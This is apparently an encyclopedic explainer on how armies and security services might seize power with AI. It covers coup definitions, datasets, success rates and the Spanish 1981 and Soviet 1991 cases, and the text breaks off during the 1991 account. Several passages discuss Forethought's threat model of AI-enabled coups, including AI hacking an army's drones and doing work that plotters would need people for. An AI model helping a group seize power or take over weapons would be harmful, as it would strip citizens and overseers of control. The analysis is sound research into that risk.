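# Militaries and security services as independent actors in AI-enabled seizures of power

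## What would it mean for an army or security service to seize power with AI?

Soldiers, and less often police and spies, sometimes take over the state that employs them. The *Coup d'État Project*, a register kept by the University of Illinois's Cline Center, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026. Rulers and plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, including troops to hold the streets, clerks to run the ministries, and analysts to read the intercepts. Any of them can refuse, stall or leak the plans. AI may reduce the number of people needed to seize power.

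Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI, set out this worry at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI does work that plotters would otherwise need many people to do. Forethought thinks such an attempt would most likely come from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials. Officers already command armed people, but they cannot count on those people to follow them against their own government.

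### Coups, self-coups and civilian control

Political scientists use the word "coup" more narrowly than newspapers do. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define it as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. Because the attempt must be illegal, they don't count the Thai general who advised the prime minister to step down amid mass protests in 2008. Because it must be overt, they also leave out plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent as an excuse for repression. An attempt can count as a coup even if nobody dies, and it succeeds if the plotters hold power for seven days. The Soviet officials who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, failed by this definition because they held power for only three days.

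In a self-coup, a sitting leader breaks the law to extend or enlarge his or her own power, usually with the help of armed forces. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) counted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. The usual example is Peru, where President Alberto Fujimori shut down Congress in 1992 with the army's support. Most Peruvians went along with it, according to TheCollector's *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed*, and they re-elected Fujimori in 1995. When President Pedro Castillo tried the same thing in December 2022, the armed forces refused to back him and Congress removed him within hours.

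Under civilian control, elected or appointed civilians decide policy and the armed forces carry it out. In 2021, for example, President Joe Biden overruled senior American commanders on the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and they carried it out. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) describes the long-standing difficulty of having a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask but subordinate enough to do only what they authorise.

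The best-known answer comes from the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, who proposed a kind of bargain in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Civilians decide when and how the country uses force, and they leave officers free to plan and run the operations. In return, officers become experts in what Huntington called the "management of violence" and stay out of politics. Huntington named this objective control, and generations of American officers have been taught it. Risa Brooks (2020) describes the bargain in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* and objects that the line between political and military matters is far less clear than it requires. She also thinks the bargain leaves officers without a good response when politicians try to enlist them as allies.

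Civilian control also doesn't protect against every kind of coup. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, the law professor Rosa Brooks (2025) describes how President Donald Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and many other senior officers in 2025 and replaced them with people he considered more loyal. She finds this disturbing but concludes that civilians were "most assuredly controlling the military". An army that obeys its president in everything will never take power for itself, but it would carry out a self-coup if the president ordered one.

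An independent actor is a military or security service that pursues power on its own initiative rather than for a civilian leader. Chile's armed forces became one in 1973, when they overthrew President Salvador Allende. Many of his civilian opponents welcomed the coup and expected the soldiers to hand them power soon, but General Augusto Pinochet kept it until 1990.

### Initiator, instrument, arbiter

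An army or security service can play three parts in a seizure of power. It can be an initiator that takes power itself, as in Chile. It can be an instrument that acts for a civilian leader, as Peru's army did for Fujimori. Or it can be an arbiter that decides which of several civilians prevails.

In *Politics and the Russian Army*, Taylor distinguishes initiators from arbiters by whether the army itself decided to get involved. In what he calls military arbitration, several people claim lawful power at once and the army has to choose whose orders to obey, even if it wanted to stay out. His modern example is Ecuador in February 1997, when Congress voted to remove President Abdalá Bucaram and three politicians claimed the presidency.

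The roles overlap. Taylor classifies Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte's seizure of power in France in December 1851 as arbitration. But Bonaparte was already president, and soldiers closed the National Assembly on his orders, which makes them look much like an instrument. According to Powell and Thyne, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's 1962 coup attempt in Senegal failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Any force that receives an unlawful order must choose whether to obey it, so it is an arbiter at least briefly.

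An army or security service seizes power with AI when it initiates the takeover and uses AI to take power for itself. A force that arbitrates a quarrel between civilians partly fits this description too, because it can demand what it wants in return and may stay on as the real power behind the winner. The case is different when a head of state has military robots trained to obey him personally, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, because he is then the one seizing power and the army is his tool.

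### From influence to direct rule

Armies can hold a good deal of power without staging a coup. *The Man on Horseback* (Finer, 1962) sorts military intervention into four levels.

The lowest level is influence, which is lawful. Officers argue for what they want and civilians decide. During President Barack Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal pushed hard for more troops, and allies in Congress and the media argued for them too. This was constitutional, though critics complained that it limited the president's choices.

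Blackmail comes next. Officers threaten the government or hint at what they might do, and if their threats work reliably, the army can veto the government's decisions. In 1959, military pressure forced the cabinet of Argentina's President Arturo Frondizi to resign, though Frondizi stayed in office.

At the third level, which Finer called displacement, the army replaces one set of civilians with another. Argentina's commanders did this in 1962, when they deposed Frondizi and a civilian senator took over the presidency. The highest level is supplantment, in which soldiers push the civilians out and govern themselves, as General Ne Win's soldiers did in Burma the same year.

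Displacement can leave an army in control from behind a civilian government. Finer observed that even after a successful intervention, soldiers tend to put up a quasi-civilian front and retire behind it as fast as they can. Zimbabwe in 2017 may be an example. The army ended Robert Mugabe's thirty-seven years in power, and another politician from the ruling party became president. Day and Khisa, in *Rethinking Civil-Military Relations in Africa*, call the episode more a reshuffle of elites than a full-blown coup. Finer also pointed out that an army can bring down a government simply by refusing to defend it against rioters or a foreign enemy.

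Finer thought the puzzle was why armies ever stay out of politics, though most people assume that soldiers naturally obey civilians. Armies are better organised than any civilian body, have a highly emotional symbolic status, and hold nearly all the weapons. The two main reasons he gave for their staying out were that soldiers lack the technical skill to administer a complicated economy and that they lack the legitimacy to rule.

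Finer argued that how much those weaknesses matter depends on a country's political culture. At one end he put countries such as Haiti, where he believed an army could more or less ignore public opinion. At the other he put Britain, Canada and the United States, which have strong parties, unions and churches, and where nearly everyone agrees on who may lawfully govern. He expected military intervention to be weak or absent wherever people were firmly attached to civilian institutions.

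Finer also disputed Huntington's claim that professionalism keeps officers out of politics. German and Japanese officers were highly professional but still intervened. Professional pride can even push officers to intervene. They may come to see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government of the day, decide that only they are competent to settle the size and equipment of the forces, or balk at orders to coerce the government's domestic opponents.

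AI would most obviously help a junta with the administrative weakness. Software that can do the work of clerks and planners would let it run more of a modern state without the goodwill of civil servants. It is much harder to see how software would make anyone accept the junta as the rightful government.

### The armed bodies

Finer wrote about "the armed forces", as did many scholars of his generation. Later definitions of a coup are often wider. *A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) collects thirteen definitions from 1639 to 2019, and several of the more recent ones include police, paramilitaries or security forces as possible plotters. The distinction matters because these bodies and the armed forces control different things.

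| Body | What it mainly controls | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Regular armed forces | Force: most of the troops and nearly all the heavy weapons | Everyday closeness to the leader |
| Intelligence agencies | Information: intercepts, files, informers, often surveillance of the army itself | Enough armed people to hold a capital |
| Presidential guards | Access: they stand next to the leader and hold the palace | The numbers to hold a country |
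| Police and paramilitaries | Force spread through streets and towns, and local knowledge | Aircraft, armour and artillery |

The line between militaries and intelligence agencies is blurred. The CIA has a paramilitary arm, the Special Operations Group, which carries out raids and missile strikes, and the agency has played a large part in American drone strikes. Rosa Brooks argues that the military is no longer the only institution, or even the main one, with the means to coerce a whole society, because cyberattacks, disinformation and AI now offer other ways to do it. If she is right, an intelligence agency's shortage of troops matters less than it used to.

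### The AI systems that matter

Four kinds of AI system are relevant, and armed forces have got much further with some than with others.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can read, write, plan and analyse, so they could take over some of the staff work that a commander now divides among many subordinates. In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel such models for back-office work and other tasks. By September 2026 some 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) reports a higher figure, which another official gave that month. Officials also said they would spread the most capable models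 across the department's secret and top-secret networks.

Surveillance systems sift camera footage, phone records and messages to find and track people. Police and intelligence services have used face recognition and automated analysis of intercepted data for years. More than 100,000 American military personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines feeds from many sensors and helps identify targets. No system can yet monitor an entire officer corps, or an entire population, and interpret the data with hardly any human analysts.

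Cyber tools break into computer networks or defend them. Armed forces already run offensive cyber operations routinely. The most important use for a coup is for a small group to hack into the rest of the army's drones and robots with AI and take control of them. Forethought treats this as a future capability, and it depends on armies first fielding enough of these machines to make taking them over worthwhile.

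An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments do not agree on the term, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an accepted meaning a critical gap in American policy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, recounts two cases in which weapons that fit this description killed people. In a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024, ten drones flew to a field, found their own targets and killed at least two soldiers. In July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator, set to look for propane tanks at a petrol station, failed to clear a building and killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It steered with a small Nvidia computer that the company does not sell in Russia but buyers can find on resale markets, according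 to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. A force with no official supplier could therefore obtain at least the parts.

These drones are still crude compared with what an independent seizure of power would require. An operator chooses an area or a type of object, and the drone flies into whatever matches. It cannot guard a ministry, search a building or arrest a president. Robots that could do those things, and so replace soldiers altogether, do not yet exist.

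## How often have soldiers taken power, and where?

Every military takeover so far has depended on people, so the historical record shows what officers can do without AI. Since 1950, soldiers and other insiders have tried to unseat a government about 490 times, and about half of the attempts succeeded. That averages roughly one attempt per country every 25 years, but few countries are close to this average because coups cluster in poor countries that have had coups before. Most of the countries that lead in AI have had no successful coup since 1950.

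### What the lists count

Researchers agree on the broad pattern of coups but not on the totals. Powell and Thyne started from fourteen earlier lists, checked 1,259 alleged coups and rejected about 810. The rejected cases included 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 with no open move against the leader, 153 rebel offensives and 52 self-coups. Their final list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

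They relied heavily on Western newspapers, which could have missed failed coups in countries with few foreign reporters. To test for this, they checked whether the events they couldn't verify came mostly from particular regions or periods, and found no statistically significant pattern.

The Cline Center counts more kinds of event. Its current list of 1,161 events includes 281 conspiracies as well as successful and failed coups. It also includes seizures of power by rebels and by sitting leaders. The Center classes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a coup by dissidents and an "auto-coup", its term for a self-coup.

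The Cline total also grows when researchers review old cases. The Cline Center's edition of early 2024 had 1,000 events. Of the 161 added since, 113 came from another global list called Colpus or from events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Only 48 came from the yearly search for new events. Most of the increase comes from recoding, so comparing the two editions' totals would exaggerate any recent rise in coups.

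In *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) sort coups in the Colpus dataset by whether they aim to replace the whole ruling group or only the leader. They find that poverty makes the first kind more likely, but not the second. Zimbabwe's 2017 coup looks like the second kind.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its own list of coups with five others, including those by Monty and Donna Marshall, Naunihal Singh and Erica De Bruin.

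| List | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center, military coups only | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |

The number of successful coups varies little between lists, from 207 to 238. The number of failed coups varies far more, from 202 to 320, probably because a failed mutiny is easier to miss or misread than a change of president. Even lists with nearly the same total can differ on individual cases. Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. They left out attempts led by civilians and counted a coup as successful only if the plotters held power for ten days.

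### The base rate and its limits

Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, uses an updated version of Powell and Thyne's data, with 491 attempts and 245 successes since 1950. Over the same period there were a little more than 12,000 country-years, a country-year being one country observed for one year. The base rates are therefore:

- attempts: 491 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 4% a year
- successes: 245 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 2% a year

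If every country had a 2% risk of a successful coup each year, its chance of at least one within a decade would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That is far too high for Norway and far too low for Bolivia, which had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984, or about two every three years. *Coups and regimes* attributes 154 of the 491 attempts to eleven countries. Venezuela had thirteen attempts, all of which failed. Mexico had none between 1917 and 2000, although it was authoritarian throughout.

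Powell and Thyne counted 169 coup attempts in Africa up to 2010, 145 in the Americas, 72 in the Middle East, 59 in the rest of Asia and 12 in Europe. These attempts took place in 94 countries.

The success rate needs care too. Half of all attempts succeed, but that doesn't mean a general picked at random would have an even chance. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, describe the plotter's choice with a simple formula:

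expected value = p × B + (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance of success, B is the value of winning, and C is the value of losing, which is negative because losing can mean prison, exile or death. A rational officer attempts a coup only if its expected value is higher than that of doing nothing. Zhu also assumes that B and C are about equal in magnitude, so the officer should act only when p is above one half. Officers who see worse odds don't try, so lists of coups don't include them.

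The assumption is a strong one, and the data don't quite fit it. If plotters judged their chances well and insisted on better than even odds, noticeably more than half of them should succeed. Some must be overconfident, and others act because waiting looks even more dangerous. Idi Amin, for example, seized power in Uganda in 1971 while President Milton Obote was trying to remove him from his command. Still, if plotters do choose their moment, anything that improved their odds, including AI, might mainly increase the number of attempts and only slightly raise the success rate.

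### Poverty, past coups and type of regime

Scholars have proposed about a hundred causes of coups. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 of them on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. They ran more than three million regressions with different combinations of these causes to see which ones kept their effect regardless of what else was included. Most did not, though the test was severe and a factor that failed it may still matter. Slow economic growth, previous coups and other political violence had the strongest support.

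Previous coups may make new ones more likely because each officer wants to know that the others will join in, and a recent coup shows that it can be done. The link with slow growth is harder to interpret because coups also damage growth and investment, so a country can get stuck in a cycle of coups and slow growth.

Researchers disagree more about whether poverty itself matters. John Londregan and Keith Poole argued in 1990 that underdevelopment is almost a necessary condition for a coup, and many later researchers agreed. Others think the level of income has an ambiguous effect and that growth is what matters. Jonathan Powell argued in 2012 that the characteristics of the military matter more than the economy does. The Colpus finding may explain part of the disagreement, because a study that counts reshuffles and changes of regime together will make the effect of poverty harder to see.

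Democracy's effect on coups is also disputed. Democratic governments usually have more legitimacy, but autocrats can spend more on protecting themselves. Curtis Bell found in 2016 that democracy affects whether coups succeed more than whether anyone attempts them.

Among dictatorships the differences are large. *coups and regimes* divides them by who holds power and gives each type's share of all country-years and of all coup attempts. Combining those shares with the overall total gives rough annual rates:

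| Type of regime | Share of country-years | Share of attempts | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military junta | 5.6% | about 22% | about 16% |
| Rule by one strongman | 13% | 23% | about 7% |
| Rule by a dominant party | 22.6% | 16.7% | about 3% |

Governments already run by soldiers suffer the most coups. Junta members share power, distrust one another and command troops. A ruling party, by contrast, usually has settled rules for choosing the next leader, and its army is tied to the party. The combined figure for democracies, monarchies and all other governments is just under 3%, but it covers both Denmark and fragile new democracies, so it is a poor guide to either.

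### Rich democracies and the leading AI states

Roughly twenty countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and most of western Europe, have been prosperous democracies more or less continuously since about 1950. None of them has had a successful military coup in that time.

Among rich democracies, France came closest to a military coup. In May 1958, officers who wanted to keep Algeria French took over Algiers, paratroopers landed in Corsica, and the army prepared to move on Paris. Parliament then voted Charles de Gaulle into office. The vote makes this blackmail in Finer's sense rather than a coup, but the army still brought down the government. In 1961, generals in Algiers rebelled against de Gaulle, but their revolt collapsed within days.

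A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. Twenty countries with no successful coups over 75 years make 1,500 country-years, which puts their risk below about 0.2% a year, a tenth of the world average. The rule assumes that each year is an independent trial, which is questionable when the same stable countries are counted every year. So 0.2% is a rough ceiling for countries like these under the conditions of the past 75 years.

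The United States and China, which build the strongest AI models, have very different political systems, but neither has had a successful military coup since 1950. The American case that comes up most often is Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election, in which a sitting president tried to keep power. China belongs to the dominant-party group. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong died, Premier Hua Guofeng used the leadership's own guard unit to arrest four rivals, later known as the Gang of Four.

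South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory for AI chips. General Park Chung-hee seized power there in 1961, when the country was very poor, and it remained a military dictatorship until 1987. South Korea was rich and had been democratic for decades by December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly in an attempt that lasted a few hours.

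### Who leads coups

In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) identified the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them, and civilians led few. Senior officers were the largest group, but middle-ranking and junior soldiers also led a substantial share.

The exact split depends on how one defines a senior figure. De Bruin used rank, and attributed 189 of 409 attempts (46%) to colonels or lower ranks. Albrecht and colleagues asked whether the leader already belonged to the political elite, for instance as defence minister, chief of staff or member of a junta. By that measure, outsiders led 286 of 477 attempts (60%).

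Egypt shows why the two measures differ. In 1952 Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led the coup against the monarchy. Albrecht and colleagues count this as a coup by outsiders, even though a general, Muhammad Naguib, was among the plotters. They count Nasser's removal of Naguib two years later as a coup by insiders, because the colonel by then sat on the ruling junta.

They find that insiders are much more likely to succeed. Insiders also tend to keep the existing system with different people in charge. When outsiders win, the regime often collapses, which can lead to a new dictatorship or, sometimes, to democracy.

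The rank of a coup's leader affects what it means to call the army an independent actor. When the chief of staff takes power, nearly the whole army may be acting together. But a major who leads a coup is usually trying to overthrow the generals as well as the president, and most of the army may not know about it until it is announced.

### Self-coups

Ordinary coups have become much less common. Powell and Thyne found a peak in the mid-1960s, with twelve successful coups in 1963 and twelve in 1966. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010. Powell and Thyne's updated totals imply even fewer recent attempts, about three a year up to 2023.

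Self-coups, by contrast, have become more common. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who helped create Colpus, wrote in Asia Times after Yoon's attempt that they had recorded 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the most recent decade. Self-coups have replaced ordinary coups as the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the end of the Cold War.

Other counts are higher because they cover more. Goldsmith's 147 self-coups include those by dictators, and he set aside another 90 candidates that didn't fully meet his criteria. Zhu counts only leaders who overstayed their terms, and finds 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024. Zhu writes that such cases have outnumbered ordinary coups since 2000. Powell and Thyne's data contain roughly 70 ordinary attempts between 2001 and 2023, so Zhu's claim can be true only if about two-thirds of the 110 cases date from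 this century. Since 1950, ordinary coup attempts have outnumbered Goldsmith's self-coups by more than three to one.

Self-coups succeed far more often. Chin and Wright put the success rate for elected leaders at more than four in five, and 87 of the 110 attempts Zhu counts (79%) succeeded. A president already holds office and only needs the army to go along. Most failures happen when military and party elites desert the leader. The long-term trend is therefore for armies to start fewer seizures of power themselves and to act more often as instruments and arbiters in other people's.

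### The wave since 2020

Then soldiers began taking power again. They did so in Mali in 2020 and 2021, in Myanmar, Guinea and Sudan in 2021, twice in Burkina Faso in 2022, in Niger and Gabon in 2023, and in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. Many lists add Chad in 2021, where officers installed the dead president's son instead of the constitutional successor. With Chad, that makes twelve successful coups in a little over five years, the same number as in 1963 alone.

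The wave fits the older findings well. Eleven of the twelve coups were in Africa. All ten countries had experienced at least one earlier coup attempt, and all except Gabon, an oil exporter, are among the world's poorer states. There is no sign so far of coups spreading to rich or long-established democracies.

In Madagascar, young people began protesting in September 2025 over power and water cuts. On 11 October an army unit called CAPSAT, which handles personnel and logistics, refused to act against the protesters and joined them. President Andry Rajoelina fled the country, and within a week CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, had become president. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009. This fits Finer's point that an army can topple a government by declining to defend it, although here the commander also took power himself.

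The case of Guinea-Bissau is less clear. On 26 November 2025, soldiers took power and stopped the announcement of the presidential and parliamentary election results. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló announced the coup himself, and the opposition suspected that he had arranged it to avoid defeat. He denies this. General Horta N'Tam became head of state and promised to return power to civilians within a year.

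allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026) reports that the soldiers were still in charge a year after the coup. When Embaló announced in the autumn of 2026 that he would come home and run for president, the authorities replied that it was not safe enough. They purged his allies from the army, the government and the civil service. They partly lifted a ban on political activity in late November, but the main party leaders remained in exile, and the election promised for 6 December 2026 has no new date. If the opposition's suspicion is right, the army first carried out a self-coup for Embaló and then decided to keep power for itself.

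Some recent attempts have failed. In December 2025, loyal troops and Nigerian aircraft put down a coup attempt by soldiers in Benin within hours. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought the junta's loyalists in Niger's capital. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls this the regime's most significant challenge since it took power. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) describes it as a mutiny by young soldiers, while Powell and Thyne have provisionally added it to their data as a coup attempt.

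## Why do some military coups succeed and others fail?

The soldiers who tried to seize power in Benin in December 2025 lost within hours. Yet about half of all coup attempts succeed, often when the plotters command only a small part of the army. The outcome depends mostly on whether the rest of the army expects the plotters to win.

### Battles, elections and coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on his list of coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Many were Ghanaian officers, because he studied seven attempts in Ghana in detail. His theory competes with two older ones.

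One explanation is that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. Singh objects that both sides belong to the same country and want to govern it without destroying it. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a review of Singh's book, reports his finding that the losing side usually surrenders or flees once the other side gains the advantage. Officers told Singh that they would not sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause, which helps to explain why most coups kill few people.

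Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed. This counts against the other theory, which treats a coup as a violent election in which officers back the side they agree with and the more popular side wins. Civilian opinion isn't a reliable guide either. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because polls showed most citizens rejecting military rule. After an exchange with Singh, the reviewer conceded that such polls don't predict how people will react to a later coup.

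Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Drivers, for example, care much more that everyone keeps to the same side of the road than which side it is. Officers do have preferences, so Singh uses a standard puzzle in which a couple favour different entertainments for the evening, but each would rather go to the other's choice than go alone. Similarly, an officer may prefer the government to the plotters but would rather serve under either than fight fellow soldiers on the losing side.

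### A worked example

Suppose an officer has to choose between joining a coup and staying loyal, and values the possible results like this:

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins | +1 | −3 |
| Officer stays loyal | −1 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but their order is realistic, since joining a failed coup is the worst result. If p is the officer's estimate of the chance of success, the expected values are:

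- joining: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3
- staying loyal: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0 = −p

Joining is better for an officer when 4p − 3 > −p, or p > 0.6, where p is the chance he gives the coup of succeeding. An officer who puts that chance at 55% will stay loyal, even though he thinks the coup will probably succeed.

The officer's politics can shift this threshold. If he likes the plotters and would gain 2 from their victory, the threshold falls to 50%. If he dislikes them and would gain nothing, it rises to 75%, but he will still join if he is sure enough that they will win.

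The chance of success also depends on what the other officers do, so a change in their beliefs can reinforce itself. Suppose ten battalion commanders face the original payoffs, and three put the chance of success at 55%, three at 50%, two at 45%, one at 40% and one at 35%. At first, nobody joins. Then the plotters seize the radio station and announce that the army is with them, which raises every estimate by ten percentage points. Assume also that each time more commanders declare for the coup, everyone's estimate rises by another five points.

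| Stage | Rise in estimates so far | Commanders above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the broadcast | 0 | 0 |
| After the broadcast | 10 points | 3 |
| After three declare | 15 points | 6 |
| After six declare | 20 points | 8 |
| After eight declare | 25 points | 9 |
| After nine declare | 30 points | 10 |

If the broadcast had raised the estimates by only four points, the most optimistic commanders would have reached 59% and nobody would have moved. A slightly less convincing announcement can therefore make a coup that would have succeeded completely fail completely, even with the same troops and opinions.

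Unlike private telephone calls, a broadcast also lets every commander know that the others have heard the same message. Capturing a headquarters can have a similar effect, because the plotters' orders then arrive through the usual channels and each commander assumes that the others are obeying them. The capture also makes it harder for loyal officers to find one another.

Singh therefore thinks plotters should use their airtime to say that they have already won and that everyone important has joined them, even if it isn't true, rather than to explain their grievances. He blames the failure of Hugo Chávez's 1992 coup attempt in Venezuela, which had widespread support, on a garbled message.

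### Why generals win more often than captains

Singh sorts coups by whether their leaders come from the top of the army (usually generals), the middle (majors to colonels) or the bottom (captains and below). He finds that coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed. Political standing has a similar effect. Albrecht and colleagues put the success rate at 76% for insiders and 29% for outsiders.

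Singh argues that generals can make a coup look already decided because they know the other commanders personally and people are used to obeying them. Junior officers usually have to begin with force, which makes bloodshed more likely and shows everyone that the generals do not support the coup.

The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Generals also command more troops, and they may be better at judging when the government is weak. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz raises the related problem that plotters may get a convincing message out only because the army already regards the government as illegitimate, in which case the message isn't the real cause of their success. She also cites a 1967 attempt in Ghana that Singh says nearly succeeded because the plotters confused their seniors so well. It ended when loyal mid-level officers confronted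 and arrested the plotters.

### How small a force can be enough

The best-known account of coup tactics is *Coup d'État*, a handbook by the strategist Edward Luttwak, first published in 1968. Quinlivan (1999) writes in *Coup-Proofing* that it profoundly influenced nearly everyone's thinking about coups. The revised edition (Luttwak 2016) also covers how prolonged economic distress can make stable democracies vulnerable.

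Luttwak defines a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. Most of the army doesn't need to join, as long as it does nothing. If five of an army's hundred battalions join the coup, five resist and the other ninety stay in barracks, the two sides are equal in number and the plotters have the advantage of surprise.

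Some units stay out of a coup because their commanders are waiting to see who is winning, and others because they are too far away to arrive in time. The plotters lose both advantages if the coup drags on, so Luttwak advises them to strike all their targets almost simultaneously. That takes many trained people, and usually only the armed forces can supply them. This force is small compared with the army but large enough to make secrecy difficult, since any recruit might report the plot. Officers might therefore want AI to do some of the work.

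Luttwak's advice relies heavily on coordination, although scholars usually treat him as the main proponent of the battle theory. The ninety passive battalions decide the result, and many of them stay passive because they are unsure who will win.

### Spain, February 1981

Less than four years after Spain held its first free elections since General Francisco Franco's dictatorship, officers tried to reverse the transition to democracy. Many in the army resented the legalisation of the Communist Party in 1977 and the plans to give the regions more autonomy. The Basque separatist group ETA, which mainly targeted soldiers and police, killed 92 people in 1980. Unemployment was close to 20%, and Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez resigned in January 1981.

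The plot had three leaders. Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero belonged to the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, and had served a short prison sentence for an earlier plot. Lieutenant General Jaime Milans del Bosch commanded the military region of Valencia. General Alfonso Armada, a former secretary to King Juan Carlos I, planned to become prime minister. According to Muñoz Bolaños, in *La VII Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23F*, the plan was to create an emergency that would force parliament to accept Armada as head of a coalition. The plan required the generals who commanded the military regions to show the country that the army was in charge.

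On the evening of 23 February, Tejero and 200 armed Civil Guards stormed the lower house of parliament while it was voting on a new prime minister. They held the deputies and ministers for 18 hours. *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) reports that the plotters' recorded conversations include instructions to "shoot to kill" after one warning shot. In Valencia, Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets, declared an emergency and waited for the other regions to follow.

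In Spain's failed coup of February 1981, the plotters did not get the support they expected from other units. A general in the plot failed to take over the armoured division near Madrid that was supposed to seize the capital's key points. Soldiers occupied the state television headquarters for over an hour and then left. The colonel in charge of an air base outside Valencia refused to join and threatened to send jets against the tanks of General Milans del Bosch, one of the plotters.

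Some Spanish commanders wanted to join the attempted coup of 23 February 1981 but didn't dare. In Valladolid, Lieutenant General Ángel Campano was ready to support it, but his subordinates were opposed. According to Muñoz Bolaños's *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F*, Lieutenant General Antonio Elícegui in Zaragoza also favoured the coup but held back because his fellow commanders couldn't agree on a common position. Muñoz Bolaños concludes that the coup failed because the army's leaders were divided and those who sympathised with it did not want to fight their colleagues.

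The plotters were divided too. Shortly before midnight Armada went to the parliament to propose his coalition, which was to include Socialists and Communists. Tejero wanted military rule and turned him away.

All three leaders claimed to speak for the king, so much depended on what he said. He spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders, and shortly after 1 a.m. he went on television in uniform to denounce the coup. At 4 a.m. he told Milans del Bosch that "this must end once and for all", according to a document quoted in Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup*. Milans del Bosch gave up about an hour later, and Tejero surrendered around midday. A court sentenced all three leaders to thirty years in prison.

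Muñoz Bolaños rejects the usual account that the king stopped Spain's 1981 coup. The timing partly supports him, because nearly seven hours passed between the attack on parliament and the king's broadcast, and no other region rose in that time. But the king's telephone calls to commanders could have made the difference before the broadcast. In his memoirs he writes that half the commanders favoured the coup but would not go against him. Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) notes that the 153 documents Spain released in February 2026 contain no transcript of those calls, so this rests on his word. The king's calls and the generals' uncertainty about one another could both have mattered. A general who was wavering because he didn't know what the others would do had a much easier decision once the king had told him that they were staying loyal.

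One of the released documents, of uncertain authorship, is supposedly the plotters' review of what went wrong. The first mistake it lists is leaving the king free.

### The Soviet Union, August 1991

The Soviet plotters looked much stronger. On 18 August 1991 they cut President Mikhail Gorbachev off at his holiday villa in Crimea. The next morning a committee that included the vice-president, prime minister, defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB announced that he was ill and that it had taken charge. The plotters wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would have transferred much of the central government's power to the republics. They sent tanks into Moscow and controlled state television.

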